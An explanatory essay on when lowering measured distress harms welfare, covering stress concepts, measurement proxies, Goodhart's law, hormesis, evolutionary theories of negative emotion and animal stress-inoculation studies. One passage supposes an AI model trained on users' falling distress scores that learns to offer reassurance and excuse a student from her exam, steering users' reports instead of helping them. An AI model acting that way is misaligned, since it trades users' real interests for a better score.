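# Why minimizing measured distress can harm the people it is meant to help

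## Distress as a measure of how people are doing

Distress is the everyday word for negative affect, which means unpleasant feelings such as fear, sadness, anger, frustration or pain. Clinics, governments and technology companies all measure it, and many of them treat a lower score as a sign that people are doing better. Often they are right. But suppose a tutor excuses a student from an oral exam she dreads, and she feels better within a minute. A mood questionnaire that afternoon would show an improvement. Whether the tutor helped her depends on things the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as whether she needed the exam for her degree and how she will feel about the next one. The question is when lowering measured distress leaves people worse off and when it is the right thing to do.

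### Feelings, stressors and the body's response

In *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (1988), Watson, Clark and Tellegen describe negative affect as a general dimension of subjective distress that includes anger, contempt, disgust, guilt, fear and nervousness, with calm at its low end. Psychologists commonly use this definition. Enthusiasm and energy belong to a separate dimension, positive affect. The two dimensions correlated at only −0.12 to −0.23 in six large samples, made up mostly of students, although other researchers using other scales have found a stronger correlation. If Watson and colleagues are even roughly right, a person can have very little distress and very little joy at the same time.

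A stressor is the event or demand that challenges a person, and the stress response is the reaction of body and mind to it. Writers often use "stress" for both. Lu, Wei and Li (2021) try to clear up this confusion in *The evolution of the concept of stress and the framework of the stress system*. They define a stressor as something that challenges homeostasis, the body's stable internal state, and the stress response as the process that restores it. In higher animals, a strong enough challenge sets off a chain of signals from the brain to the adrenal glands, which release the hormone cortisol.

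A stress response can occur without any feeling. Plants, fungi and isolated cells have stress responses, and people don't feel the oxidative damage in their own tissues. Distress can also arise with no outside stressor present, from a memory or a worry. *The Reaction to Social Stress in Social Phobia* partly illustrates this. It compared people with social phobia and healthy volunteers on the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic before a panel. The two groups showed no significant difference in bodily stress measures, but the people with social phobia reported more stress, both straight afterwards and a week later, when the panel was no longer present.

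Eustress is stress that benefits the person who experiences it. The endocrinologist Hans Selye popularized the word, and in *Stress and distress* (1975) he contrasted the "pleasant eustress" of fulfilment and victory with the distress of frustration and failure. Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman later distinguished the two by how a person appraises a challenge. As *Developing and Evaluating the Comprehensive Hierarchical Eustress Review (CHER)* summarizes their account, a challenge can produce eustress if a person judges that she has the resources to meet it, and distress if she judges that she does not. *Brain–body responses to chronic stress* instead counts stress as eustress when the response improves performance and outcomes.

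If eustress is pleasant by definition, a programme that removes only unpleasant feeling leaves it intact, and there is little to worry about. The discussion below instead defines eustress by its results, so it can include a dreaded exam that does a student good. A programme that tries to reduce her dread might then take away the benefit too.

Hormesis is a pattern in which small doses of a stressor leave a person healthier than no dose would, and large doses leave them less healthy. Lu and colleagues' main example is a group of reactive oxygen molecules that cells need at moderate levels to work normally, but that damage proteins and DNA in excess. A hormetic curve relates health to the amount of a stressor, so it does not measure how anyone feels. Scientists also dispute how widely the pattern holds, especially for radiation.

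Allostasis means staying stable by varying, as when blood pressure rises for a sprint and falls during sleep. In *Stress and the individual*, McEwen and Stellar (1993) applied the idea to longer periods and defined allostatic load as the harm from chronic exposure to heightened or fluctuating neural and hormonal responses. *Allostasis and allostatic load* (2000) explains that the same hormones protect the body in the short run. Hormesis concerns how large a challenge is, while allostatic load concerns how often challenges come, how long they last and whether the response shuts off afterwards, so a dose that would help once may do damage if repeated daily.

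Allostatic load can build up in people who seem to be doing fine. Koo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Allostatic load profiles, resilience, and psychosocial adaptation in young adults*, measured 15 blood markers in 165 young adults and classed 33 of them as more dysregulated than the rest. Being in that group correlated only weakly with depressive symptoms (0.21). Koo and colleagues also cite earlier research on rural African American youth, some of whom showed every outward sign of coping well with adversity but still had a high load in early adulthood, which researchers call "skin-deep resilience".

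In the student's case, the exam is the stressor, her racing heart and her cortisol are part of the stress response, and her dread is negative affect. The episode is eustress if it leaves her better off. If one exam strengthens her but ten in a week wear her down, the pattern is hormetic. She would accumulate allostatic load over years of such weeks without recovery.

### What the measurements capture and miss

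A distress signal is any measurement that someone treats as a sign of negative affect. Most are questionnaires. Watson and colleagues' scale consists of ten words: distressed, upset, hostile, irritable, scared, afraid, ashamed, guilty, nervous and jittery. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they have felt each one, so totals range from 10 to 50. The score is informative. A small sample of 61 psychiatric inpatients averaged 26.6 when rating how they felt in general, compared with 18.1 in the main sample.

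Scores depend on the period the question covers, averaging 14.8 for "right now" and 22.1 for the past year. Watson and colleagues also place sadness and lethargy at the low end of positive affect, so the list contains no word for sadness, and a listless, grieving person could score as calm.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Perceived Stress Scale (PSS)* describes a ten-item questionnaire on how often in the last month people found their lives unpredictable, uncontrollable and overloaded. Each item is scored from 0 to 4. High scores are associated with high blood pressure, depression and susceptibility to infection. But people with the same total can have different troubles. *Not all distress is the same* describes two components of the 14-item Chinese version, tension and lack of control. A sedative might reduce a person's tension without giving her more control over her life.

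Every questionnaire also relies on memory. In its guidelines for national statistics offices, the OECD (2025) considers measures of feeling most accurate when people report on a short period, such as the last 24 hours. But a measure of yesterday's mood does not by itself capture what yesterday's events led to, which also matters for welfare.

Hospitals commonly ask patients to rate their pain from 0, for no pain, to 10, for the worst pain imaginable. This takes seconds, and it may be all a nurse needs for a patient with a broken leg. But the rating leaves out the cause of the pain and what the patient can do despite it. Two patients may both rate their pain 6 even though one can walk to the shops and the other cannot get out of bed.

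Cortisol, the favourite bodily alternative to self-report, often does not rise and fall with the stress people report. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm to study how people respond to threat in social interactions* covers eight studies that tested the link directly, and only two found a significant correlation. A broader review that it cites found one in 27% of studies. In most of the experiments on social support, company reduced the bodily response while reported stress stayed high. Heart and blood-pressure measures track reported stress no better. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* cites a figure of 25% for the share of laboratory studies that found a link, along with experiments in which suppressing the bodily response did not change how much stress people reported.

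These percentages count significant results, and a small study can easily miss a modest link, so they do not show that bodily responses and feelings are unrelated. Timing also explains some of the mismatch. In *The psychometric properties and temporal dynamics of subjective stress*, most questionnaire averages had no significant correlation with cortisol in hair, yet the estimated correlation reached about 0.37 for self-reports from three to eight weeks before the hair sample. Cortisol may also reflect something broader than distress. Ghoussoub, Gagnon-Mailhot and colleagues note in *Discordance between a stress biomarker and self-reported stress* that its known triggers include novelty and unpredictability. People often enjoy novelty, so a cortisol reading is evidence about the stress response but does not by itself show how someone feels.

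Software can also estimate distress from facial expressions, and companies can infer it from user ratings such as a thumbs-down. Both are cheap enough to collect by the million. However, people may frown because they are concentrating or smile to hide misery. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked one reply, which may have been correct but unwelcome advice. Users also usually rate a reply before they have acted on it and found out whether it was any good.

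### Proxies under pressure

All these measurements are proxies, quantities that people measure and act on in place of what they care about. Here, that is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person over time. Everyone has to use proxies, and a doctor who asks about pain and then looks for its cause is using one well. But when someone makes the proxy itself the goal and pursues it hard, it tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

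AI training applies this kind of pressure in an unusually pure form. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The algorithm repeats this cycle many times, using the number without any information about what the developers meant it to measure.

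Suppose a company rewards its model according to how much a user's distress falls between the first message and the last. The student writes the night before her exam. One reply goes through the syllabus with her and finds two topics she does not know, which may well upset her more before it helps. Another reassures her that a single exam hardly matters and drafts a note asking for her to be excused. The reassuring reply earns the higher reward that night. Over thousands of similar conversations, training makes such replies more common, even though no one at the company wanted students to miss exams.

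Before training, the score might have been a decent guide, because conversations that calmed people were mostly conversations that helped them. Training favours any reply that lowers the score, including replies that don't help. The student may be worse off because a real problem goes unattended, because she never learns to cope, because she gives up something worthwhile, or because only her reported distress changes. The amount of harm depends on how strong the pressure to lower the score is, so a tutor who checks mood scores once a term is unlikely to do much harm by using them.

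### Distress and theories of welfare

Whether distress is only a proxy depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines welfare as what is ultimately good for a person. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of welfare into three families, a classification that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* treats as standard but argues against. Hedonism holds that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so distress directly makes a life worse, whatever else it leads to. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires overall. The student's dread then reduces her welfare only to the extent that she wants to be rid of it, and she may want to become a doctor more than she wants to be rid of the dread. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad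 for people whether or not they want them. Some lists include pain among the bad things, which makes distress one part of welfare among several. If a list omits pain, distress is at most evidence that something on the list is missing.

Even a strict hedonist has reason to be careful with a distress score. Hedonism concerns felt pleasure and pain over a lifetime, while the score is a record of only the pain over a day or a month. The encyclopedia gives the example of a visit to the dentist, where a person weighs present pain against possible future pain. Someone who cancelled every appointment would have lower pain ratings this week but, by the hedonist's standard, probably a worse life. People who hold the disputed view that relieving suffering should come before all other goods also need to know whether an intervention reduces suffering over time or only postpones it.

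The OECD's statisticians treat feelings as one of three components of subjective well-being. The other two are people's evaluations of their lives and eudaimonia, the sense that what one does is worthwhile. Subjective well-being is itself one part of a wider idea of well-being that also includes health, income, safety and social connections.

### Three claims of rising strength

Critics of minimizing distress can easily confuse three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that lowering distress sometimes harms people, and one well-documented kind of case is enough to establish it. For example, a painkiller does harm if it masks appendicitis and the patient stays at home.

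A stronger claim is that having no distress is worse than having some. The appendicitis case doesn't support this, since the patient would be best off with a healthy appendix and no pain. Supporting it would take evidence that people with almost no distress fare worse than similar people with a moderate amount, and that the lack of distress is the cause. Lu and colleagues defend a related view about stress. They call too little stress "sustress" and argue that it may weaken the body's capacity to absorb disturbance. But much of their case rests on physiology, and a cell's need for mild chemical challenge is poor evidence that people need to feel afraid, since they might get all the challenge they need from work they enjoy.

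Even if some distress were better than none, adding more would not necessarily help, because most people already have some. Watson and colleagues' main sample averaged 18.1 when rating how they felt in general, on a scale whose lowest score is 10. If, for illustration, the best score were 14, zero distress would be worse than some, but extra distress would still harm the average participant. Selye advised people to find their own natural stress level because individuals differ. A convincing test would have to add distress to people's current lives and find them better off later. It would also have to show that the unpleasant feeling itself caused the improvement, since a student might learn just as much from an exam she sat calmly.

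Some employers have acted on the idea that some stress is good and enhances performance. The Yerkes–Dodson law, which is popular in management, holds that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal. *Eustress, distress, and interpretation in occupational stress* blames the use of this law, and a drift in the meaning of "stress", for bad management of stress at work. It recommends dropping the idea that some stress is good. That recommendation may go too far, but even if the law were right, a manager who wanted to use it to justify a heavier workload would first have to find out which side of the peak each employee was on.

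## A model of how lowering distress can lower welfare

A tutor who excuses a student from an oral exam could leave the student worse off in four ways. Each has a different cause, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Four routes

Lost warning happens when distress would have drawn attention to a problem, and someone removes the distress but leaves the problem:

*distress falls → the cause goes unattended → the cause does more damage*

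The student's dread may come from gaps in her knowledge, which will remain if reassurance ends the dread and she stops revising.

Lost practice happens because people learn to handle some difficulties only by facing them:

*exposure to difficulty falls → coping skills stay weak → later difficulties hurt more*

A student who has never spoken in front of examiners will probably find her first job interview harder than one who has.

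Lost activity can happen without any later distress. Many worthwhile things are partly unpleasant, and the surest way to escape the unpleasant part is to give up the whole thing:

*avoidance rises → distress falls and the activity stops → life holds less of value*

A man who finds parties awkward may stop going to them. His evenings become calm, and he meets nobody.

In an altered report, only the measurement improves:

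*pressure on the score rises → people report differently → their lives stay the same or get worse*

A hospital patient who notices that nurses are short with people who complain may start rating his pain a 2 when it is a 6. Training an AI system on users' reports can likewise push it towards changing what users report.

One decision can set off several of these at once. Excusing the student might cost her both the practice and the degree.

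### Lost practice in numbers

Lost practice means less distress now but more later, which makes it the easiest of the four to calculate. Let x be the amount of exposure to something difficult, such as mock exams, in units that each cause one unit of distress now. Exposure builds a capacity to cope equal to ax − bx², where a is how fast the person learns at first and b determines how much capacity is lost by overdoing it. That loss, bx², hardly matters at small doses but grows with the square of the dose.

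Later on, a hardship arrives that would cause h units of distress to someone with no practice, and the person's capacity reduces it. The weight δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is how much a unit of later distress counts compared with a unit now. The total is then

total cost = x + δ(h − ax + bx²)

A very small dose x adds x to the distress now and takes about δax off the weighted distress later, so exposure helps only if δa is greater than 1. As the dose rises, each further bit of exposure takes less off later distress, and the best dose is the point where the next bit adds as much distress now as it takes off the weighted distress later. Setting the derivative of the total, 1 − δa + 2δbx, to zero gives that dose as (δa − 1)/(2δb).

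A student who learns quickly, with a = 3, b = 1, δ = 0.8 and h = 3, has a best dose of 0.875. The table compares this dose with others. Its last column gives the total for an otherwise identical student who learns a third as fast at first (a = 1).

| Exposure now (x) | Later hardship, a = 3 | Total cost, a = 3 | Total cost, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.875 | 1.14 | 1.79 | 3.19 |
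| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.10 | 4.50 |
| 1.75 | 0.81 | 2.40 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 6.00 |

For the fast learner, the best dose cuts the total from 2.4 to about 1.79, and any dose above 1.75 is worse than none. Her capacity peaks at a dose of 1.5, so a coach who wanted only to maximize her resilience would give her well more than the dose that is best for her. For the slow learner, δa is 0.8 and every dose does harm, so she is better off skipping the mock exams.

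A system that minimizes only present distress picks zero for both students, which is wrong for the fast learner and right for the slow one only by luck. A system that minimizes distress over the whole period picks 0.875 for the fast learner and zero for the slow one. Both systems minimize only distress, and they differ only in how much time they count. The fast learner therefore loses practice because the first system's time horizon is too short, an error that even a strict hedonist would want to correct.

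The weight on later distress must also reflect the chance that the hardship never comes. If the fast learner has a 40% chance of facing it, the effective weight falls from 0.8 to 0.32, δa drops to 0.96, and her best dose is also zero. This weakens the case for harsh training as preparation for hardships that few trainees will face.

In practice a tutor seldom knows how fast a student will learn. If she thinks a = 3 and a = 1 equally likely, the best dose is 0.375. That dose leaves a fast learner about 0.41 better off and a slow one about 0.19 worse off, so a small trial dose is reasonable. She can adjust it once she sees how the student responds.

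Distress in this model is only a side effect of practice, and a better teacher can reduce it. Suppose a kinder examiner halves the distress of each mock exam without making it less instructive. The fast learner's best dose then rises to about 1.19 and her total falls to about 1.27. Making practice less unpleasant helps her more than avoiding it or making it harsher. All these figures are invented, and they show only that the trade-off is possible. Experiments would have to test whether real people resemble the fast learner.

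### What a longer horizon leaves uncured

Adding up distress over years instead of a single evening fixes the problem of lost practice, at least for a system that can predict how much people will learn. It helps less with the other three ways that lowering distress can lower welfare.

When lowering distress removes a warning, adding up distress over a longer period helps if the neglected problem eventually hurts, as a rotten tooth does. But some damage doesn't hurt. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports on people born unable to feel pain. By their mid-teens, all those with mutations in the genes SCN9A or NTRK1 have at least one Charcot joint, a joint destroyed by unfelt injuries. Patients with mutations in a different gene, PRDM12, had no significant joint damage of this kind, which the paper calls puzzling. *Charcot spinal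 arthropathy* describes a man with the condition who often jumped from very high places because he could not feel pain. He had several fractures and eventually lost his left leg below the knee, though his pain ratings would have been low throughout those years.

A more serious problem is that a lifetime total of distress can make an early death look like a success, because someone who dies at 20 has no distress afterwards. *The risks of unconcern* (Ristvedt, 2024) reviews evidence that low anxiety can accompany early death. In a study of Britons born in one week of March 1946, teachers judged how anxious 4,070 of them were at the age of 13. By 25, accidents had killed 16 of the 2,222 whom teachers had called "not at all" anxious and 2 of the 1,848 who had seemed somewhat or very anxious. Fifteen of the 16 were male, and one woman died in each group.

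The estimate for men is very imprecise because there were so few deaths. The calmer boys had about ten times the risk, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 79 times. Their rate of accidents that needed hospital treatment was only slightly higher than the anxious boys' rate. Calm boys may also have differed in other ways, such as enjoying danger more. Nobody had treated the boys' anxiety, so the study can't show what treatment would do.

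Measuring distress over a longer period can make the loss of activity worse. A close friendship over forty years brings quarrels and worry, and probably grief at the end. A system that counted only this evening's distress might recommend the friendship, while one that counted a lifetime's would count decades of trouble against it. Loneliness is distressing too, so the total would not always favour solitude. But however many years it covered, the total would leave out the pleasure of the friend's company and whatever else makes friendship worth having.

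Avoidance is also hard to reverse, because people who avoid something stop finding out what it is like. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, model this with a fable about a fox that comes across one burrow after another. If the fox digs, it gains a unit when the burrow holds a rabbit and loses a unit when it holds a badger. In a good environment a quarter of burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three-quarters do. The fox starts out thinking the two environments are equally likely, and learns more only by digging.

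After one badger, the chance that the environment is bad rises to 75%, and another dig would lose a quarter of a unit on average. The best strategy is still to dig again, because a fox that discovers it lives among rabbits can profit from that for the rest of its life. A fox that minimized the expected pain of the next dig would give up, which is the horizon error again. But even when Meacham and Bergstrom gave their foxes the best possible lifetime strategy, some misjudged their environment. A fox that finds a badger, a rabbit and then two more badgers puts the chance of a bad environment at 90% and stops for good. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in the good environment wrongly believed it was probably bad. Only 0.2% of those in the bad environment made the opposite mistake, because an overconfident fox keeps digging and soon meets the badgers.

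No other rule would do better on average with the same information, so planning further ahead will not help the unlucky 11%, but a companion who knew the area could. Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that people who decided as children that they were no good at maths may be in the same position. A teacher who knows they are mistaken can persuade them to try again. Letting them drop the subject makes them feel better but confirms their mistake.

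Some experimental evidence supports the existence of this trap in people. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents, after uneven early draws had suggested that one bag was better. Participants showed no lasting bias when the draws could win money, but there were signs that the false belief persisted when the aim was to avoid losses. The result fits the idea that avoiding bad outcomes preserves mistaken fears, though a task with small sums of money is very different from an anxiety disorder.

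Measuring distress over a longer period doesn't correct for altered reports, because adding up more false readings only produces a larger false total. Reports can be altered without anyone lying. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must build up its food reserves before it can breed. It burns one unit of food at each step and gains two by foraging. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is near. In the model, the animal flees less readily when predators are common, because the danger will still be there at the next step, when the animal will be hungrier, and it would starve if it ran from every noise.

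The usual expectation holds again if the danger is likely to pass soon or if fleeing uses up no reserves. But where danger is constant, the calmer of two groups of caged animals could be the one that feels less safe. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish used to a high level of risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues, though the wider evidence is mixed. A workforce may likewise have stopped complaining because it has become used to a high level of risk.

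Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, suggest another reason why measured distress might stop matching people's circumstances. They propose that feelings evolved from the mechanisms that steer simple animals towards food and away from harm. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the sensory neurons involved appear to respond to relative changes in a chemical's concentration rather than its absolute level. If human feelings work similarly, which is speculative, distress would mostly track whether things are getting worse, and someone whose situation was bad but steady might report very little distress.

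### The smoke-detector principle

The value of a warning depends partly on how often it is right, and many evolved warnings are usually wrong. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Nesse, a psychiatrist who works on evolutionary medicine, explains why natural selection would still produce them. Suppose a noise might come from a lion. Fleeing burns 100 calories and gives complete protection, while an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories. Fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of these flights will be false alarms, but still normal. Strictly, the 99% applies only to noises at the threshold, since louder ones are more likely to come from lions. People likewise put up with smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because missing a real fire would be much worse.

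The principle supports both sides of the argument about relieving distress. Suppose an animal hears 100 noises, each with a 2% chance of being a lion. Fleeing from all of them uses 10,000 calories. Ignoring all of them leads, on average, to two attacks and a loss of 20,000 calories. Silencing a single alarm is therefore harmless 98 times out of 100, but silencing every alarm doubles the loss. Because the harm is concentrated in a few cases, a clinic that checked on a small number of patients the next day might find them all grateful.

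Better information changes the result. If a lookout can tell lions from other noises, the animal flees only twice and spends 200 calories. Even a lookout who misses one lion in ten brings the average loss down to 2,180 calories. In *What's Your Law?*, Nesse (2004) applies the same condition to drugs that block pain, fever, vomiting or panic, arguing that blocking gives a net benefit only if we can anticipate when the normal response is likely to be essential. Doctors can often anticipate this, and when the harm comes from a lost warning, that knowledge matters more than the length of the horizon.

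Many defences, such as pain and fever, also vary in strength. Nesse argues that the best level of such a defence minimizes the total harm from the defence itself and the threat it protects against. The total changes very little near that minimum, so weakening the defence slightly should add almost no harm, but turning it off altogether could add much more.

The calorie figures leave out a further reason to relieve distress. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so the misery of a false alarm counts only to the extent that it interferes with those, but the person who feels it has every reason to count it in full. If the terror of each flight is as bad for her as losing another 400 calories, an alarm is worth having only when the chance of a lion is above 5%. An alarm perfectly adjusted for reproduction would then be too sensitive for her own good, even in the environment where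 it evolved.

Doctors have directly tested the effect of suppressing a warning signal. For decades surgeons withheld strong painkillers from patients with sudden abdominal pain until they had a diagnosis, because they feared the drugs would mask signs of the cause. *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain*, from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, covers eight randomized trials from before 2010. It concludes that opioids relieved pain without increasing the risk of a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision.

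Payne and Neupane (2026) are more cautious in *Efficacy and Safety of Opioid Analgesia in Acute Abdominal Presentations*. In one of the larger trials they review, doctors reached an accurate diagnosis for 86% of patients on morphine and 85% on placebo, but the margin of error runs from 11 points worse with morphine to 12 points better. In another, morphine changed the rigidity of patients' abdomens more often than placebo did, though doctors diagnosed both groups about equally well. Payne and Neupane still advise against routinely delaying pain relief to protect the diagnosis. These patients had already come to hospital because of their pain before they received morphine, so staff could look for the cause by other means. The trials provide no evidence that it would be safe to take morphine at home and ignore the problem.

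Other defences are riskier to block, or the risk is unknown. Nesse's example of drastic harm is a patient who gets pneumonia after surgery because doctors suppressed their cough too much. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* suggest not lowering fever in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The best estimate from four trials is 43 extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 48 fewer to 174 more. That is too uncertain to count as evidence of harm, but it is also a poor basis for assuming that patients are safer when they are more comfortable.

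More worry also doesn't always lead people to act on a warning. Ristvedt and colleagues asked 69 people with rectal cancer how long they had taken to realize that their symptoms might be serious. The third who scored lowest on a scale of harm avoidance took a median of 30 weeks, compared with 9 and 12 weeks in the other two groups, although a standard anxiety questionnaire showed no clear link. In a larger study that included colon cancer, less anxious men took 17 weeks and more anxious men took 2, but more anxious women took 26 weeks and less anxious women took 9. The study found some evidence that anxious women were more likely to attribute their symptoms to stress. People who are always worried may find it hard to tell when a worry is a sign of real danger.

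### Is low mood a signal too?

Fear and pain have fairly obvious uses, but researchers disagree about whether low mood has one. *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations* (Turner 2024) compares three evolutionary theories of low mood and defends Nesse's, on which low mood keeps people from wasting effort when they are unlikely to succeed. Nesse simulated three strategies. One always invested a fixed amount, one always invested 10% of its resources, and a "moody" one invested less after failures and more after successes. The moody strategy did best when the environment was moderately predictable, so that failures tended to follow failures. If the theory is right, cheering someone up while she spends her savings on a hopeless business could remove a useful warning.

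One rival theory is that low mood protects people who have become a burden to their group by making them withdraw and avoid conflict. Turner objects that people also feel low after private failures, such as botching a painting no one else will see. Another theory is that low mood helps people avoid infection and recover from it. Turner replies that depressed people wash less, which would make infection more likely. But this evidence comes largely from people with depression, and their behaviour may show how the mood system breaks down rather than what it is for.

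There is also evidence against Nesse's theory. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle points out that starving animals become more active and take more risks, though they should save energy if the theory is right. Turner answers that hunger overrides low mood in such extreme cases. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since its defenders can attribute any burst of activity to some stronger motive.

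The sharpest disagreement is about depression. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective*, Hollon, Andrews and Thomson (2021) argue that most non-psychotic disorders of negative affect, including depression and anxiety, are probably adaptations. According to one version of this view, the analytical rumination hypothesis, depression helps people concentrate on complex problems. *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* also describes the more common view that rumination makes people more likely to become depressed and that in severe depression it may interfere with clear thinking.

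Wolpert (2008), in *Depression in an evolutionary context*, accepts that sadness and mild depression are useful because they prompt people to make up for a loss, but compares severe depression to sadness that has become malignant. Sharpley and Bitsika (2010), in *Is Depression “Evolutionary” or Just “Adaptive”?*, agree that withdrawing from a bad situation may bring short-term benefits, but argue that depression fails two of the three criteria for a product of natural selection. Even if it met all three, that would be weak evidence that depression is good for the person who has it, because a trait that makes people miserable can still spread if it increases reproduction.

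Bergstrom and Meacham (2016), in *Depression and anxiety*, offer a more convincing middle position. They think that some of the adaptive theories may explain ordinary low mood, but that none explains symptoms as severe and prolonged as those of clinical depression. They favour a model by Pete Trimmer and colleagues in which an individual learns by trial and error whether effort pays. Stopping after repeated failure is sensible on the whole, but some individuals fail through bad luck in good conditions, stop trying, and never learn that effort would have paid. Like the foxes that gave up digging, they are following a good rule, but their low mood wrongly signals that effort is useless.

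This bears on Suncire-Nerison's hypothesis, in *Adaptive signal theory* (2026), that treatment aimed only at suppressing symptoms may leave the underlying threat response unresolved. That could well be true of a patient whose distress comes from a violent partner. It is less plausible when the distress has itself become a cause of the patient's problems. Bergstrom and Meacham describe how low mood reduces motivation, leading to poor work and strained relationships, which make the person feel more hopeless. Effective relief of such a patient's low mood would also remove one of the causes of her problems.

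## Experiments on cells, animals and exercising bodies

The calculation of lost practice assumed that facing one difficulty makes a person better able to cope with the next. Biologists can test a version of that assumption directly by giving a chosen dose of a stressor to some cells or animals but not others, then measuring both groups later. Their experiments show that a little stress sometimes leaves an organism stronger, but few of them measured what an animal or a person feels.

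### The hormetic curve

In a typical experiment on hormesis, a toxicologist grows seedlings in several concentrations of a weedkiller and measures them after a week. Seedlings in a very weak solution may grow taller than seedlings in plain water, but as the dose increases, their height peaks, falls back to the untreated level and then drops below it. If the toxicologist plots a harm such as deaths instead of height, the curve is inverted and looks like a U or a J.

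The boost is usually modest, peaking at 30 to 60% above the untreated level, according to Edward Calabrese, the American toxicologist who has done most to promote the idea. If seedlings in plain water grew 10 cm, seedlings given the best dose would typically grow 13 to 16 cm. The highest helpful dose is often about 10 to 20 times the lowest.

The usual explanation is that a mild stressor triggers defences that outlast it. In exercise, a well-studied example, working muscles produce reactive oxygen molecules, which can damage cells but also carry signals. *Antioxidants and Exercise* (Mănescu, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of these molecules, hydrogen peroxide, rises within minutes and briefly alters proteins that control the cell's behaviour. Gene activity changes over the following hours, and the muscle itself changes over weeks. Among other things, it makes more of the enzymes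 that neutralize reactive oxygen, so it is better prepared for the next session. Moderate exercise also makes cells break down and recycle more of their worn-out parts, according to *From frailty to resilience* (Cosarderelioglu, Walston and Abadir, 2025). The muscle hardly changes when exertion is too light to produce a strong signal, and damage outpaces repair when exertion is too heavy.

Biologists broadly accept that such responses exist. *The missing hallmark of health* (López-Otín and Kroemer, 2024) lists "hormetic regulation" among eight biological hallmarks of health. Calabrese makes the much broader claim that hormesis is a general feature of how living things respond to chemicals, radiation and other stressors. He and Linda Baldwin searched 20,285 toxicology articles and found 195 with data good enough to test for it. These contained 668 dose-response curves, of which they classed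 245 (37%) as hormetic. Of 1,089 individual doses below the level where harm normally begins, 213 produced a response that differed clearly from the untreated level in the direction hormesis predicts and 7 produced one in the opposite direction, whereas chance would have produced roughly equal numbers.

The count makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out selection bias. About 99% of the articles had no usable data, and a researcher who sees a surprising boost at a low dose has more reason to publish it than one who sees no effect. The 37% is a poor guide to how often hormesis occurs. Most of the curves that Calabrese and Baldwin examined were not hormetic, so even if the figure were accurate, nobody could assume that a small dose of a new stressor would help.

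Critics also object that improving one measure may not benefit the organism. A chemical might make an animal grow faster but also make it less fertile, and researchers who measured only growth would count this as a benefit. Even a clear benefit may be limited to sick animals. Gary Heinz of the US Geological Survey found that low doses of methylmercury, a nerve poison, improved the hatching of mallard eggs. He pointed out that the flock might have had a mild infection that the mercury treated, in which case healthy ducks would not have benefited.

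The dispute is sharpest over radiation. In Taiwan, about 10,000 people lived for years in flats that builders had unknowingly made with radioactive steel. One analysis counted 7 cancer deaths among them, compared with the 232 it calculated would be expected without the radiation. But it didn't properly adjust for age, and many residents were children or young adults, who seldom die of cancer. The US National Research Council considers radiation hormesis unproven, although a French report in 2005 was more favourable to it.

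Calabrese's papers acknowledge support from the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation, and critics fear that companies will use hormesis to argue for weaker limits on pollution. His funding is a good reason to want confirmation from scientists with other backers, though it doesn't make his data wrong. Even if he were entirely right, regulators would have another problem, because the dose that strengthens one person could poison another. People already carry different amounts of a pollutant in their bodies and differ in how sensitive they are to it.

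### Young monkeys, separated for an hour a week

Cosarderelioglu and colleagues cite experiments in which rats exposed to mild restraint or moderate electric shocks coped better with severe shocks later. The best-known work on primates comes from Karen Parker, David Lyons and their colleagues at Stanford University, who call the procedure stress inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine.

*Prospective investigation of stress inoculation in young monkeys* (2004) describes an experiment on 20 squirrel monkeys, randomly divided into two groups at 17 weeks old. Once a week for ten weeks, the researchers took each of 11 monkeys away from its mother and companions and left it alone for an hour in a cage with toys, where it could see, hear and smell unfamiliar monkeys but not touch them. The other nine stayed at home. *Stress Inoculation-Induced Indications of Resilience in Monkeys* (Lyons and Parker,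 2007) reports that separations like these make young monkeys call out in distress and move about in agitation. Their cortisol also rises, then returns to normal soon after they rejoin the group.

Eight weeks after the last separation, the team put each young monkey and its mother in an unfamiliar cage for half an hour a day for five days. The two groups behaved alike at first. Over the five days, the monkeys that had been separated came to cling less to their mothers, explore more and eat more than the others. They also had lower cortisol, both in their home cages and after the test.

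The differences lasted. At 18 months, the monkeys had to take food from a clear plastic box with one open side. When the opening faced sideways, a monkey had to resist reaching straight for the food it could see and go round the side. At their best, all the inoculated monkeys got this right every time, while fewer than half of the others did. At two and a half years, the inoculated monkeys were quicker to enter a new compartment and spent longer inside. Cortisol did not rise during that test, so Lyons and Parker conclude that these animals were more curious as well as less anxious.

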